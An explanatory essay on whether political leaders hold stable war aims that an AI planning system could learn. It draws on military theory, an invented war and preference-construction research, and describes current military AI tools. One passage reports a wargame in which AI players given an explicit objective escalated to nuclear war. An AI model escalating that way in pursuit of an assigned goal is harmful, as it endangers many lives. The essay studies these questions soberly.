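# Do political leaders hold stable war aims that an AI could learn?

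## What is a war aim, and what would it mean for an AI to learn one?

A war aim is the political result that a leader wants from a war, such as a neighbor's withdrawal from a province or a change in its government. Historians have long argued over what particular leaders wanted, usually long after the war and with the archives open. The question now matters in practice because armed forces have software that drafts military plans, and a plan is good or bad only relative to some purpose. The obvious source of that purpose for an AI planner, meaning an AI system that drafts or chooses military plans for political leaders to approve, is the leader. That works if the leader has an aim before anyone presents a plan and still has the same aim afterwards.

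Military theory has mostly assumed that leaders hold stable war aims. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that nobody in his senses starts a war without first being clear what he intends to achieve by it and how he intends to conduct it. *Determining Political Objectives* (Vego, 2025), a guide by a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, bases a procedure on that passage. Political leaders set the objective, with military advice, and commanders then design operations to reach it. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell for military options, and Powell answered that he had to know the political objectives first. Vego thinks Powell was right, though Cheney had started with the options.

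### An invented war

Suppose a country called Keld has seized a valley from its neighbor, Marn. A dam in the valley supplies Marn's capital with water. Marn's president goes to war to get a settlement under which Keld can never again cut off the water. That settlement is her war aim. Her generals propose to retake the dam and silence the artillery on the ridge above it. Those are military objectives, things that forces can seize, hold or destroy, and they matter because they are supposed to lead to the settlement. Her means are two divisions, an air force and a war loan. Her constraints are the limits on what she can do or dares to do: an election is nine months off, an ally has closed its airspace to her bombers, and Keld's powerful patron might enter the war if Marn's troops marched on Keld's capital.

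Her staff brings her three plans. Marn can bomb Keld's power stations until Keld signs a treaty, retake the dam and stop there, or drive on the capital and replace the government. These plans are her option set, the courses of action she believes are available when she chooses. She chooses the second plan.

One observer concludes that the president wanted only the water. Another concludes that she would love to be rid of Keld's government but that fear of the patron stopped her. Each has attributed a revealed aim to her, which is an aim that an observer infers from a leader's choices because it would explain them. A stated aim is one she declares, whether to parliament or to her closest adviser. When stated and revealed aims differ, it is not obvious which to believe.

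Many constraints are invisible from outside. Vego distinguishes a mismatch, where a country's means are too small for its ends, from a disconnect, where the means are sufficient but the country is unwilling to use them, or feels politically or psychologically unable to. His examples of a disconnect are the American failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan. An analyst can detect a mismatch by counting military divisions, but this won't reveal a disconnect, which an outside observer could mistake for a leader having modest aims.

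### What would make an aim stable

A stable aim stays the same across time, wording and option sets when the relevant facts have not changed. Someone with enough access could test Marn's president for all three kinds of stability.

If her war aim is stable, she should give the same answer when asked in March and again in May what the war is for, provided nothing relevant has happened in between. Her answers also shouldn't depend on wording. If she is told that a proposed ceasefire would return 70 percent of the valley, and on another occasion that it would leave 30 percent of the valley in Keld's hands, she should accept it both times or refuse it both times, because it is the same ceasefire.

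A new option can change a leader's choice without showing that her aim is unstable. Suppose the president had seen only the bombing plan and the dam plan, and preferred the dam. If she is then shown the plan to march on the capital, she may like it better still. But if her aim is stable, the new plan should not make her prefer bombing to the dam, or change her account of what the war is for. Say she tells people on Monday that the war is about water, sees the plan for the capital on Tuesday, and says on Wednesday that the war is about freeing Keld's people from their rulers. She may have held the larger aim all along and thought it out of reach. Or she may have formed it in response to the plan, which would make it a constructed preference, meaning one that a person forms while choosing or answering rather than one they already had. Psychologists have found many such preferences in laboratory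 choices.

A leader whose ranking of outcomes is perfectly stable can still revise her demands when the facts change, even every month of a bad war. If the patron moves an army to the border in April, and in May the president settles for half the valley, she may be applying the same ranking to new circumstances. Clausewitz held that the value of the political object determines how much a state should sacrifice for it, and that the state must give the object up once the effort exceeds that value. Vego likewise tells leaders to modify or abandon their objectives when conditions change drastically.

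A fair check is to ask what the president would have said in March if she had known what she knew in May. If the answer is "half the valley", the new facts explain the change. The check is hard to apply because wars produce news every day, and anyone who wants to defend a reversal can find a new fact to justify it. A new option can also be news. When the generals propose a plan to take Keld's capital, the president learns that they think they can take it.

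Whether a leader's aims are stable also depends on which kind of aim one means. An ultimate aim is something a leader wants more or less for its own sake, such as the country's security or staying in office. An operational aim is a nearer goal that serves an ultimate one, such as taking a particular city. The operational aim can change while the ultimate aim stays the same. If Keld reroutes the water through a second dam, Marn's army needs a different target, but the president's ultimate aim has not changed.

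Real cases show how much the levels can differ. In October 1973 Egypt went to war with Israel, and in Vego's account President Anwar Sadat's objective was to create a political crisis that would open the way for negotiations, not to recover the land Egypt had lost in 1967. An observer who saw only the Egyptian army's movements would very likely have guessed that he wanted the land. In 1866, after Prussia had beaten Austria, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck decided against a triumphal entry into Vienna because Prussian policy did not require it. He wanted to remove Austria from German affairs but keep it as a possible friend later. King William I and the senior generals strongly opposed such modest terms. So "the leader" can be several people, and an AI planner working for Prussia that summer would have needed to know whose aim counted.

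A planner needs an aim that is specific enough to rank plans but general enough to stay the same after a bad week of fighting. Britain's objective in the Falklands War of 1982, to restore British administration of the islands as quickly as possible, is about specific enough. Nearly every leader looks steady if the aim is "security", but a planner cannot use that aim to decide where to stop an advance. Leaders have reasons to be vague, however. Vego observes that a broadly worded objective makes it easier to compromise later without losing support at home or face abroad.

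### Three ways to learn an aim

The simplest way for an AI to learn an aim is for someone to state it, but this has proved difficult even well below the level of presidents. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates and compares courses of action. Its program manager, Amar Marathe, says that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle. The researchers address this by letting commanders draw on a shared map, which works better for a flanking movement than for a peace settlement. Political leaders also often refuse to write down their ideas, Vego notes, because opponents could use the document against them if things went wrong.

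A stated aim can also leave out something important. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players avoided war when left to set their own agendas, and avoided it again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the game went nuclear. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell what caused the difference from three setups with only a few runs of each. But the objective didn't specify how much Red should be willing to lose before settling for less, a limit that a human president would probably have taken as understood.

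A second way is to infer the aim from choices, mainly through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes numerically, and the AI system searches for behavior that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts with somebody's observed behavior and looks for the reward function that would explain it.

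For Marn, the program might begin with three candidate scorings. The first gives points only for a secure water supply. The second gives many points for a new government in Keld and subtracts even more for a war with the patron. The third gives most of its points for winning the election, and a quick, easy victory would be enough for that. For each candidate, the program works out which plan a person with those priorities would have chosen, given the president's beliefs about the options and their likely results, and compares this prediction with what she did. It then gives more weight to the candidates that predict her decisions well and less to the others. Her choice of the dam fits all three, so the program has to look at more decisions, for which the candidates may predict different choices. The scoring is identifiable if enough data of this kind would leave only one possible answer.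 Whether a leader's aims are identifiable from choices, when constraints shaped every choice, is a hard question with its own mathematics.

The remaining way to learn the aim is elicitation, which covers any procedure for getting people to express what they want, such as a question, a ranking or a choice posed for that purpose. An AI planner could ask the president whether she would accept inspectors at the dam if Keld kept the ridge, or which plan she would pick if the patron were certain to stay out. She will never face that second situation, but she can imagine it. A well-designed program would also pick questions to which the remaining candidate aims predict different answers, making each answer more informative than a decision she happened to face. But every question has a particular wording and set of options, and if the president's aims are sensitive to these, the questioning may change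 what it was meant to measure.

### AI in war planning in late 2026

AI already does a good deal of military planning work, most of it well below the level of war aims. All U.S. combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, use the Maven Smart System for intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, U.S. Central Command had Anthropic's Claude, working through Maven, draw up and rank about 1,000 targets. NATO (2026) announced that its own version of Maven had reached full technical operational capability on June 22. That same month the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into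 options for commanders "within seconds," according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, which adds that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Air Force official Eliahu Niewood said on November 30 that his service was using AI tools to explore courses of action for its own side in wargames and planned to do the same for the simulated enemy.

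These tools are best at fitting plans to means and constraints. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and the trial lasted only two weeks. A plan counted as viable if it could work with the available fuel and forces, whether or not it would bring about the political result somebody wanted. An earlier commentary in Defense One (2026) made a similar complaint about Maven in the Iran war, that nothing in the process linked the targets to overarching war aims.

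How machine-made options affect the people who choose among them is therefore already a practical question. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes tools that improve a commander's understanding of the battlefield from tools that propose courses of action and so reshape the decision. The military is buying both. The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith goes further in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), arguing that AI can affect how people interpret their purposes as well as how they pursue them. Working out a president's aims from past decisions, or by questioning the president, would require more capable systems with access at a much higher level. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, note that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, through intelligence collection and analysis, and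 they expect more direct contributions soon. An AI planner at the president's level could not simply take its purpose from a general's orders.

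## Do people have preferences before they are asked to choose?

Economists have traditionally assumed that people come to a choice with a ranking of the options and pick the highest. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have gathered evidence that this is often wrong. In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the disagreement with an old joke about three baseball umpires calling balls and strikes. The first says, "I call them as I see them," the second says, "I call them as they are," and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of the field, quotes the joke at the start.

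Tversky and Thaler described three views of people's values. In the first, values exist as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. In the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people commonly construct their values when someone asks for them. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the third view best. The difference matters in practice to an AI trying to learn a leader's war aims. If leaders know their aims directly, an honest answer to one good question is enough. If they report their aims with random error, the AI can ask several times and average the answers. But if they construct their aims when asked, the average will depend on which questions the AI asked.

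### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

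In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the students, 127 (73 percent) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, whereas carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

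Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but asks $7.50 for the long shot and $3.88 for the safe bet. His prices match the averages in the experiment, where people priced long shots $3.56 above their average payoff and safe bets 7 cents below it. If those prices are what the bets are worth to him, he would be equally happy with the long shot or $7.50, and with the safe bet or $3.88. He would rather have $7.50 than $3.88, so he should prefer the long shot, which contradicts his choice.

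Such a reversal means either that his preferences are circular or that the price he names for a bet is not what the bet is worth to him when he has to choose. The second possibility is a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished the two possibilities in 1990 by adding a sum of cash between the two prices, say $5. Someone who prices the long shot at $7.50 but then chooses $5 over it has overpriced it. Slovic reports that by this test only 10 percent of the reversals involved circular preferences. The other 90 percent were failures of procedure invariance, mainly because people overpriced the long shot.

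Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet differently from how they choose between two bets. Someone setting a price starts with the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downward for the odds, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and focuses more on the odds. One participant said that the long shot's worth had changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

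Preference reversals also occur with real stakes, when people have more reason to try than they do over imaginary bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran 14 students individually, with lengthy instructions, a roulette wheel and real winnings, and eleven still reversed at least once. The experimenter then argued with them, and two of the eleven would not change a single answer, even after he explained how he could use their answers to take points from them indefinitely. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, 87 percent of gamblers who chose the safer bet in a typical pair asked a higher price for the riskier one. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They tested thirteen ways it might be irrelevant to economics, including the possibility that people behave differently around psychologists, and still found reversals.

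Reversals also occur in choices about public policy. In a study that Slovic describes, people considered two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 percent picked that program. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programs equally attractive. Judging by those figures, only 4 percent would have picked the program that saved more lives. An AI planner could ask a president to choose between two plans or ask her what cost would make them equally good, and it might reach very different conclusions about how much she cares about casualties depending on which question it asked.

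### Wording, extra options and stray numbers

Describing the same ceasefire to Marn's president in two different ways is an example of framing. In the classic experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), people were asked to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group of 152 could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent took the certain option. A second group of 155 had the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent took the certain option. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) explains such results by a tendency to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and to seek it when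 they look like losses. The two versions may not be quite equivalent, because a reader could take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200.

People's choices also depend on which other options are available. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky asked 106 people to choose between two Minolta cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and the group split evenly. When another 115 people could also choose a top model at about $470, 22 percent took the cheapest camera, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive. This is called the compromise effect, where adding an extreme option makes the middle one more popular.

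When the top model was added, the cheapest camera lost more than half its share and the middle one, at $240, gained. If each person had a fixed value for each camera, the top model should have taken customers from the $240 camera, because the people who like expensive cameras were mostly choosing that one before. New information about the market can't be the whole explanation, since the effect appeared again when everyone looked through five cameras before choosing.

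The extra option does not have to be available. In an earlier experiment by Simonson, people chose between two calculator batteries, one of which lasted longer but was more likely to corrode. The shorter-lived battery got 66 percent of the choices when the display included an out-of-stock battery with a still shorter life and no corrosion risk. It got 40 percent when the out-of-stock battery instead had the longest life and the highest corrosion risk. By the same logic, a leader's staff could change her choice by showing her a drastic plan that everyone in the room knew was impossible.

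A related finding, the attraction effect, is that people choose an option more often when another option that is clearly worse than it is added. *The Limits of Attraction* notes that nearly all the demonstrations reduce the options to a few numbers, whereas somebody buying a television can look at the screens. That is a good reason to doubt how much the effect matters to shoppers. It is a weaker reason to doubt the effect in choices between war plans, which a president can't try out and usually sees as estimates of cost, time and casualties.

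Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether obviously meaningless numbers could change how much people would pay for things. They showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each item for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer counted, so a student might really have to buy. Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they knew which product they liked more even though they didn't know how much either was worth to them.

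The same team had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise and then say how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. Before naming a price, some had considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents and others one of 50 cents. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, so someone who saw only one group's answers might well have concluded that they reflected a fixed dislike of the noise. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that a person's first answer may be arbitrary but later answers are consistent with it.

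The size of these effects is uncertain. When the economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment about a decade later, they found a weaker effect. But even if the anchors are weak, consistent choices do not prove that a person had the preference before making the first choice. An AI that observed a leader make ten consistent decisions could not infer from their consistency alone whether she began with an aim or acquired one by making the first decision.

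### How a choice can change the reasons for it

These experiments show that preferences change when the question changes. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), found that preferences can also change simply because a person is trying to decide. The "constraints" in the title are links between considerations that ought to fit together, such as "a short commute matters a lot" and "I should take the job near home."

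In the theory, these considerations are units in a network, with links that run both ways. Units that support each other become more active, and units that conflict suppress each other. A slight leaning toward one job makes its advantages seem more important, which strengthens the leaning, and so on until the network settles. In the traditional account, influence runs only from what people value to what they choose.

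In one experiment, 80 students rated features that a job might have, such as a private office or a long commute. Later they chose between two job offers, one with a better office and commute and the other with a better salary and vacation. The researchers also put one employer in a fun part of town and the other in a dull one, which swayed most of the choices. The students then rated the features again. Those who had chosen the job with the short commute and private office rated commutes and offices as more important than before, though a fun neighborhood has no bearing on the value of an office.

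People might do this only after deciding, to feel better about a choice they can no longer change. So in a second experiment, another 80 students had to postpone their decision because one of the employers might be taken over. They rated the features while they waited, before anyone had asked which way they were leaning. On a scale where lower scores favored the better-paid job, the students who eventually took that job had already moved from −0.11 to −0.23. They finished at −0.27, so most of their shift came before they committed. Students who took the other job showed no reliable shift during the wait, so the evidence for early change comes from only one group.

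In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) brought 28 students back a week after they had chosen between jobs. The students' ratings of how desirable each job feature was, which had shifted during the choice, had returned to about where they began. With 82 more students and two pairs of jobs, ratings went back within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. The shifts had exaggerated the students' existing preferences rather than reversing them. If leaders are like these students, a president will overstate her reasons for a plan just after choosing it, so an AI would do better to wait before asking about them.

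But Simon and colleagues suggest that people may rebuild their preferences again and again when they keep going back to a decision instead of putting it behind them. Unfamiliar decisions may also change preferences for longer. The students had no real job at stake and never had to defend their choice to anyone. A president at war has to defend her choice every week, which might keep her inflated preferences from fading.

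### The case for preferences that already exist

The main reply from economics came from Plott, who had earlier tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent underlying preferences, but in an unfamiliar situation they have not yet worked out what those are. Their first choices are impulsive. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they discover what they want and their choices become consistent.

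Slovic reports that economists eventually made preference reversals disappear in experimental markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is some evidence that practice helps people discover preferences they already have, but people who become consistent may instead have built a preference. A better test is whether people given different starting points reach the same valuation. If people's dislike of a noise exists before they are asked to price it, the influence of a random number on their prices should fade with practice. In the noise experiment it did not, even after nine rounds. When Ariely and colleagues replaced individual pricing with auctions, bidders within each group came to agree, but each group settled near its own arbitrary starting point. People in groups that had first considered a payment of a dollar earned an average of 59 cents per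 noise, against 8 cents in groups that had first considered a dime.

Itamar Simonson, who ran the camera experiments, gave a different reply in 2008. He accepted that context affects choices but argued that people also have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never come across. Context effects arise largely because people find it hard to judge an option or a trade-off in isolation, so they rely on comparisons. These effects don't show that people lack underlying preferences. Someone who has never eaten a mango may have a real disposition to like mangoes, which no questionnaire would reveal but which they would discover on tasting one. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a planner much, because a president might be disposed to hate governing an occupied country and learn this only after her army had occupied one.

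The dispute is partly about the word "constructed". Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) point out in *Values and preferences* that researchers call a preference constructed when it changes with the context, and also when a person calculates it at the time of choice. They argue that all preferences are constructed in the first sense, since context always has some influence. Any leader must also calculate some of her war aims on the spot, because nobody has a stored opinion on every possible border settlement. If she calculates from the same values each time, an AI could learn those values and predict her answers. Her answers are harder to predict if the values she uses depend on the wording or the other options.

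### Which of the steadying conditions does a war decision meet?

Both camps roughly agree that preferences are steadier when people know the kind of thing they are choosing, have chosen it many times and soon find out what the choice was like. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) studied this with unfamiliar noises. Its 84 students made 45 choices between pairs of noises that differed in loudness, length and reward, and listened to each noise they chose. Beforehand, some students had made 20 practice choices that involved real trade-offs. Others had made easy choices, in which one noise was plainly the better deal, or had only read about or listened to the noises. Over the 45 choices, students' decisions grew markedly more consistent with their final ratings in every group except the one that had practiced on hard trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the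 hard practice had already steadied that group's preferences, although the groups' total numbers of inconsistencies did not differ significantly.

The students who had practiced on easy choices were more confident about their preferences than those who had practiced on hard ones, but they were no more consistent. So a leader's certainty about what she wants is poor evidence that her aim is stable.

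A decision to start a war meets few of these conditions. Most leaders have never made one, and those who have were probably facing a different enemy over a different issue. Once the war begins, leaders make repeated decisions about reinforcements, targets and ceasefire offers, but the situation has usually changed between one decision and the next. Feedback takes months and depends on what the enemy does, and leaders never see how the plan they rejected would have turned out. An adversary may exploit a leader's inconsistency, but not promptly and repeatedly enough to teach her to be consistent, the way the penalties taught traders in an experimental market.

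High stakes do not make up for a lack of experience. The effects persisted when researchers raised the money at risk in the betting and noise experiments, although no laboratory can match the stakes of a war. Leaders can, however, spend weeks on a decision, and their advisers may notice that two descriptions amount to the same ceasefire. If leaders spend that time on painful trade-offs, they may get some of the benefit that Hoeffler and Ariely saw in their hard-practice group. Unlike the students who took part in most of this research, leaders also have long experience of some things that bear on a war, such as elections, budgets and difficult allies. A leader's feelings about her constraints are therefore probably steadier than her feelings about what the war should achieve.

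Marn's president should also have some steady preferences about the result. Nearly all the students preferred the better wine regardless of their social security number. Similarly, the president will prefer a secure water supply to an insecure one, and fewer dead soldiers to more, however the question is worded. She is much less likely to have a settled view of how many soldiers' lives the ridge above the dam is worth, which a planner would need to know to compare stopping at the dam with going on to take the ridge.

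## Are leaders' preferences any steadier than other people's?

Most of the participants in those experiments were students. There is good reason to expect political leaders to be steadier, because they have spent years making decisions and defending them against hostile questions, and because parties and voters tend to pick people with firm views. But when experimenters have given politicians and officials the same problems as students, they have mostly found the same inconsistencies. Other scholars have studied leaders' careers, beliefs and speeches, and have found dispositions that seem to last for decades. Both findings can be true, since a president could hold the same view of the world for thirty years and still answer differently when her staff describe the same ceasefire in two different ways.

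### Politicians take the same tests

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to samples of citizens in the same countries, including one about a disease that threatens 600 people. According to the team's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41 percent of the politicians chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 80 percent chose it when they were described in terms of deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 percent. The wording changed the politicians' choices by 39 points and the citizens' by 35, but with only 154 politicians, this is no real difference. The effect was smaller among the Israeli politicians, but that could easily be chance because there were only 29 of them.

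In another problem, participants chose between an economic plan that would bring 3 percent growth with a 3 percent budget deficit and one that would bring 5 percent growth with a 5 percent deficit. The researchers told some participants that the first plan was existing policy and told the rest that the second was. Of the 377 politicians who answered, 69 percent of those told that the low-growth plan was existing policy chose it, compared with 34 percent of those told it was the alternative. Among citizens, the shares were 68 and 40 percent. The 35-point gap among politicians means that at least a third of them had no view about growth and deficits strong enough to outweigh a label, though it can be sensible to prefer an existing policy because change has drawbacks of its own. When a new president takes over a war, its aims are also existing policy.

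Sheffer and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that politicians are more likely than citizens to keep funding a failing project because of what has already been spent on it. Participants read that a government had put $500 million into small business loans and was either $50 million or $200 million short of getting it back. Officials asked for another $100 million and projected that they would recover both that and the missing money. Of 382 politicians, 84 percent voted to continue, against 71 percent of citizens. If past losses drove the votes, support should have been higher when the losses were larger, but politicians supported the program slightly less when $200 million was missing (81 percent) than when $50 million was (86 percent). Anyone who believed the projection also had a good reason to vote yes. Perhaps politicians trust officials' projections more than citizens do,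 which would be useful to know about a president whose generals say that one more division will rescue the campaign.

The loan problem also gives a rough idea of how much politicians' standing beliefs affect their decisions. In the same interviews, the politicians said how they felt about government intervention in the economy. Those who disliked it voted to continue the program 81 percent of the time, and those who favored it 87 percent. This difference was in the expected direction, but it was small and statistically significant in only some of the team's analyses.

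In a later experiment, Sheffer and Loewen gave a version of the disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States (*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, 2019). Wording changed their choices too. Reminding politicians that they would have to answer to the public made them take more risks, but only if they wanted to run again. So the constraint of facing another election changed how much risk these politicians said they preferred. Someone who saw only their choices might have concluded that some were naturally bolder than others.

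### People who handle risk for a living

*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), by the psychologist Valerie Reyna and three colleagues, found that wording 30 risky choices as gains or as losses swayed intelligence staff more than it swayed students. The staff were also more confident in their answers. Jarrett (2013), in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, reports that the study compared 36 intelligence staff (about three quarters of them special agents) with 63 students and 54 college-educated adults. Security professionals might do better than elected politicians, who are often generalists, because they deal with dangerous choices routinely. A group of 36 is too small to establish that experience makes framing effects worse, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience removes them.

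In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna (2018) explains such results with fuzzy-trace theory. People reading about a choice take in the exact numbers and, separately, the gist, meaning the simplest distinction that matters. In the version about lives saved, the gist is that one option saves some people and the other might save nobody. Saving some is better than saving none, so people take the sure option. In the version about deaths, the gist is that some people will certainly die under one option and possibly nobody will die under the other. Nobody dying is better than some people dying, so people gamble. Reyna argues that people rely more on gist as they gain experience, which usually helps them but makes this inconsistency larger.

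If Reyna is right, a leader can have stable values and still contradict herself. She wants to save people and wants nobody to die, and each description of the problem brings one of these to mind. Reyna notes that framing effects weaken when the same person sees both versions, because some people notice that they are equivalent and correct themselves. A president's staff, or an AI planner, could therefore reduce the effect by describing a ceasefire to her both as land regained and as land lost.

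Skill with numbers does not seem to be enough to prevent framing effects. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, tested 259 certified public accountants, who had practiced for 11 years on average, and 648 students. Framing affected both groups, and the accountants resisted it no better in a business problem than in the disease problem. The instructions stressed that every number was exact, which partly answers the objection that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Accountants are not political leaders, but if familiarity with a subject protected people from framing, the accountants should have resisted it better in the business problem.

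### How often leaders and the public react alike

Any one experiment could be unusual, so the political scientist Joshua Kertzer looked at many in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He compared how ordinary people and elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers, reacted to the same experiments. The two groups reacted significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12 percent.

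Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed this result but found a problem with interpreting it. They set aside 23 comparisons that did not really test a political reaction. In the remaining 139, what the experimenters varied clearly affected the public in only 28 cases and elites in only 30. If an experiment affects nobody, elites and the public will look alike whatever their real differences. In 43 percent of the 28 cases where the public did react, elites reacted differently.

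That higher figure is probably an overestimate. Some strong reactions in any set of experiments are flukes that the other group won't share, so selecting the cases with strong reactions exaggerates the gaps between the groups. Guntermann and Lenz think there are too few cases for a firm conclusion.

They combined near-duplicates, which left 90 comparisons, 24 of them about well-known psychological biases. Elites and the public differed significantly in 5 of those 24 and in 27 of the other 66, before any correction for the number of tests. So officials may well react differently from voters to the political content of a question, such as who is proposing a policy, but there is much less evidence that they are immune to the ordinary effects of wording.

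### Where experience seems to help

One problem that Sheffer and colleagues set does suggest that politicians are more coherent than citizens. Participants chose between $10 million for a community center in six months and a larger sum in two years, which rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million. Anyone willing to wait for $12 million should also wait for $14 million. The researchers classed the answers of 211 of 300 politicians (70 percent) as consistent, against 1,538 of 3,083 citizens (50 percent). The politicians answered in interviews and the citizens in an online survey, so some of the gap may come from differences in attention. Among people who answered consistently, politicians and citizens were about equally patient.

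Officials also seem harder than the public to sway with opinion polls. For *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez asked 253 staffers in the U.S. executive branch and 1,004 members of the public in the winter of 2022–23 whether they supported more sanctions on Russia. Some participants first read that 80 percent of Americans did. This raised support by 15.6 points among the public but by only 8.3 among staffers. The staffers may have had more settled views, or they may have already known about the polls. The gaps between the groups also shrank when Peez compared staffers with citizens who were similar in traits such as age and education.

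The clearest evidence that experts hold stronger preferences about war than the public comes from Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*. They showed pairs of invented countries to 147 State Department employees and 985 members of the public, and asked which country it would be more justified to strike. The countries varied at random in traits such as form of government, religion and whether they were American allies. State Department employees were 16 percentage points less likely to pick a country if it was a democracy, while the public was only 3 points less likely. If the country was an ally, the employees were 21 points less likely to pick it and the public 6 points less likely.

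Answers like these would make it fairly easy for an AI to learn the employees' general rules about whom to attack. But larger effects can come from more agreement within a group or less careless answering, as well as from stronger individual preferences. Each employee took the survey only once, so Scholten and Zhirkov could not tell whether the employees' answers would be the same a year later. The employees also said nothing about what a strike should achieve.

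Experience may help more in a real decision, by making a leader harder for advisers to steer. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders compares George H.W. Bush's decisions about the 1991 war with Iraq to George W. Bush's about the 2003 war. Several senior advisers, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, served both men, which makes the comparison unusually good. Saunders argues that the father's long foreign policy experience allowed him to check his advisers' work, while the son's inexperience left them with less supervision. Two presidents can't settle the matter, since the wars differed in many other ways. But even if two leaders were equally sensitive to wording, the more experienced one could be better at asking for a plan her advisers hadn't offered, and survey experiments don't test for that.

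### Beliefs that leaders bring to office

Saunders is better known for *Leaders at War* (2011), which studies beliefs that presidents form before they take office. It divides leaders by where they think threats come from. Internally focused leaders think a country is dangerous because of how it is governed, so they see a dictatorship or a failing state as a threat even when it does nothing aggressive. Externally focused leaders look at what the country does abroad and care much less about its domestic institutions. Saunders argues that when internally focused leaders intervene, they tend to want to rebuild the other country's institutions, while externally focused leaders tend to want only to reverse an attack or keep a friendly government in place.

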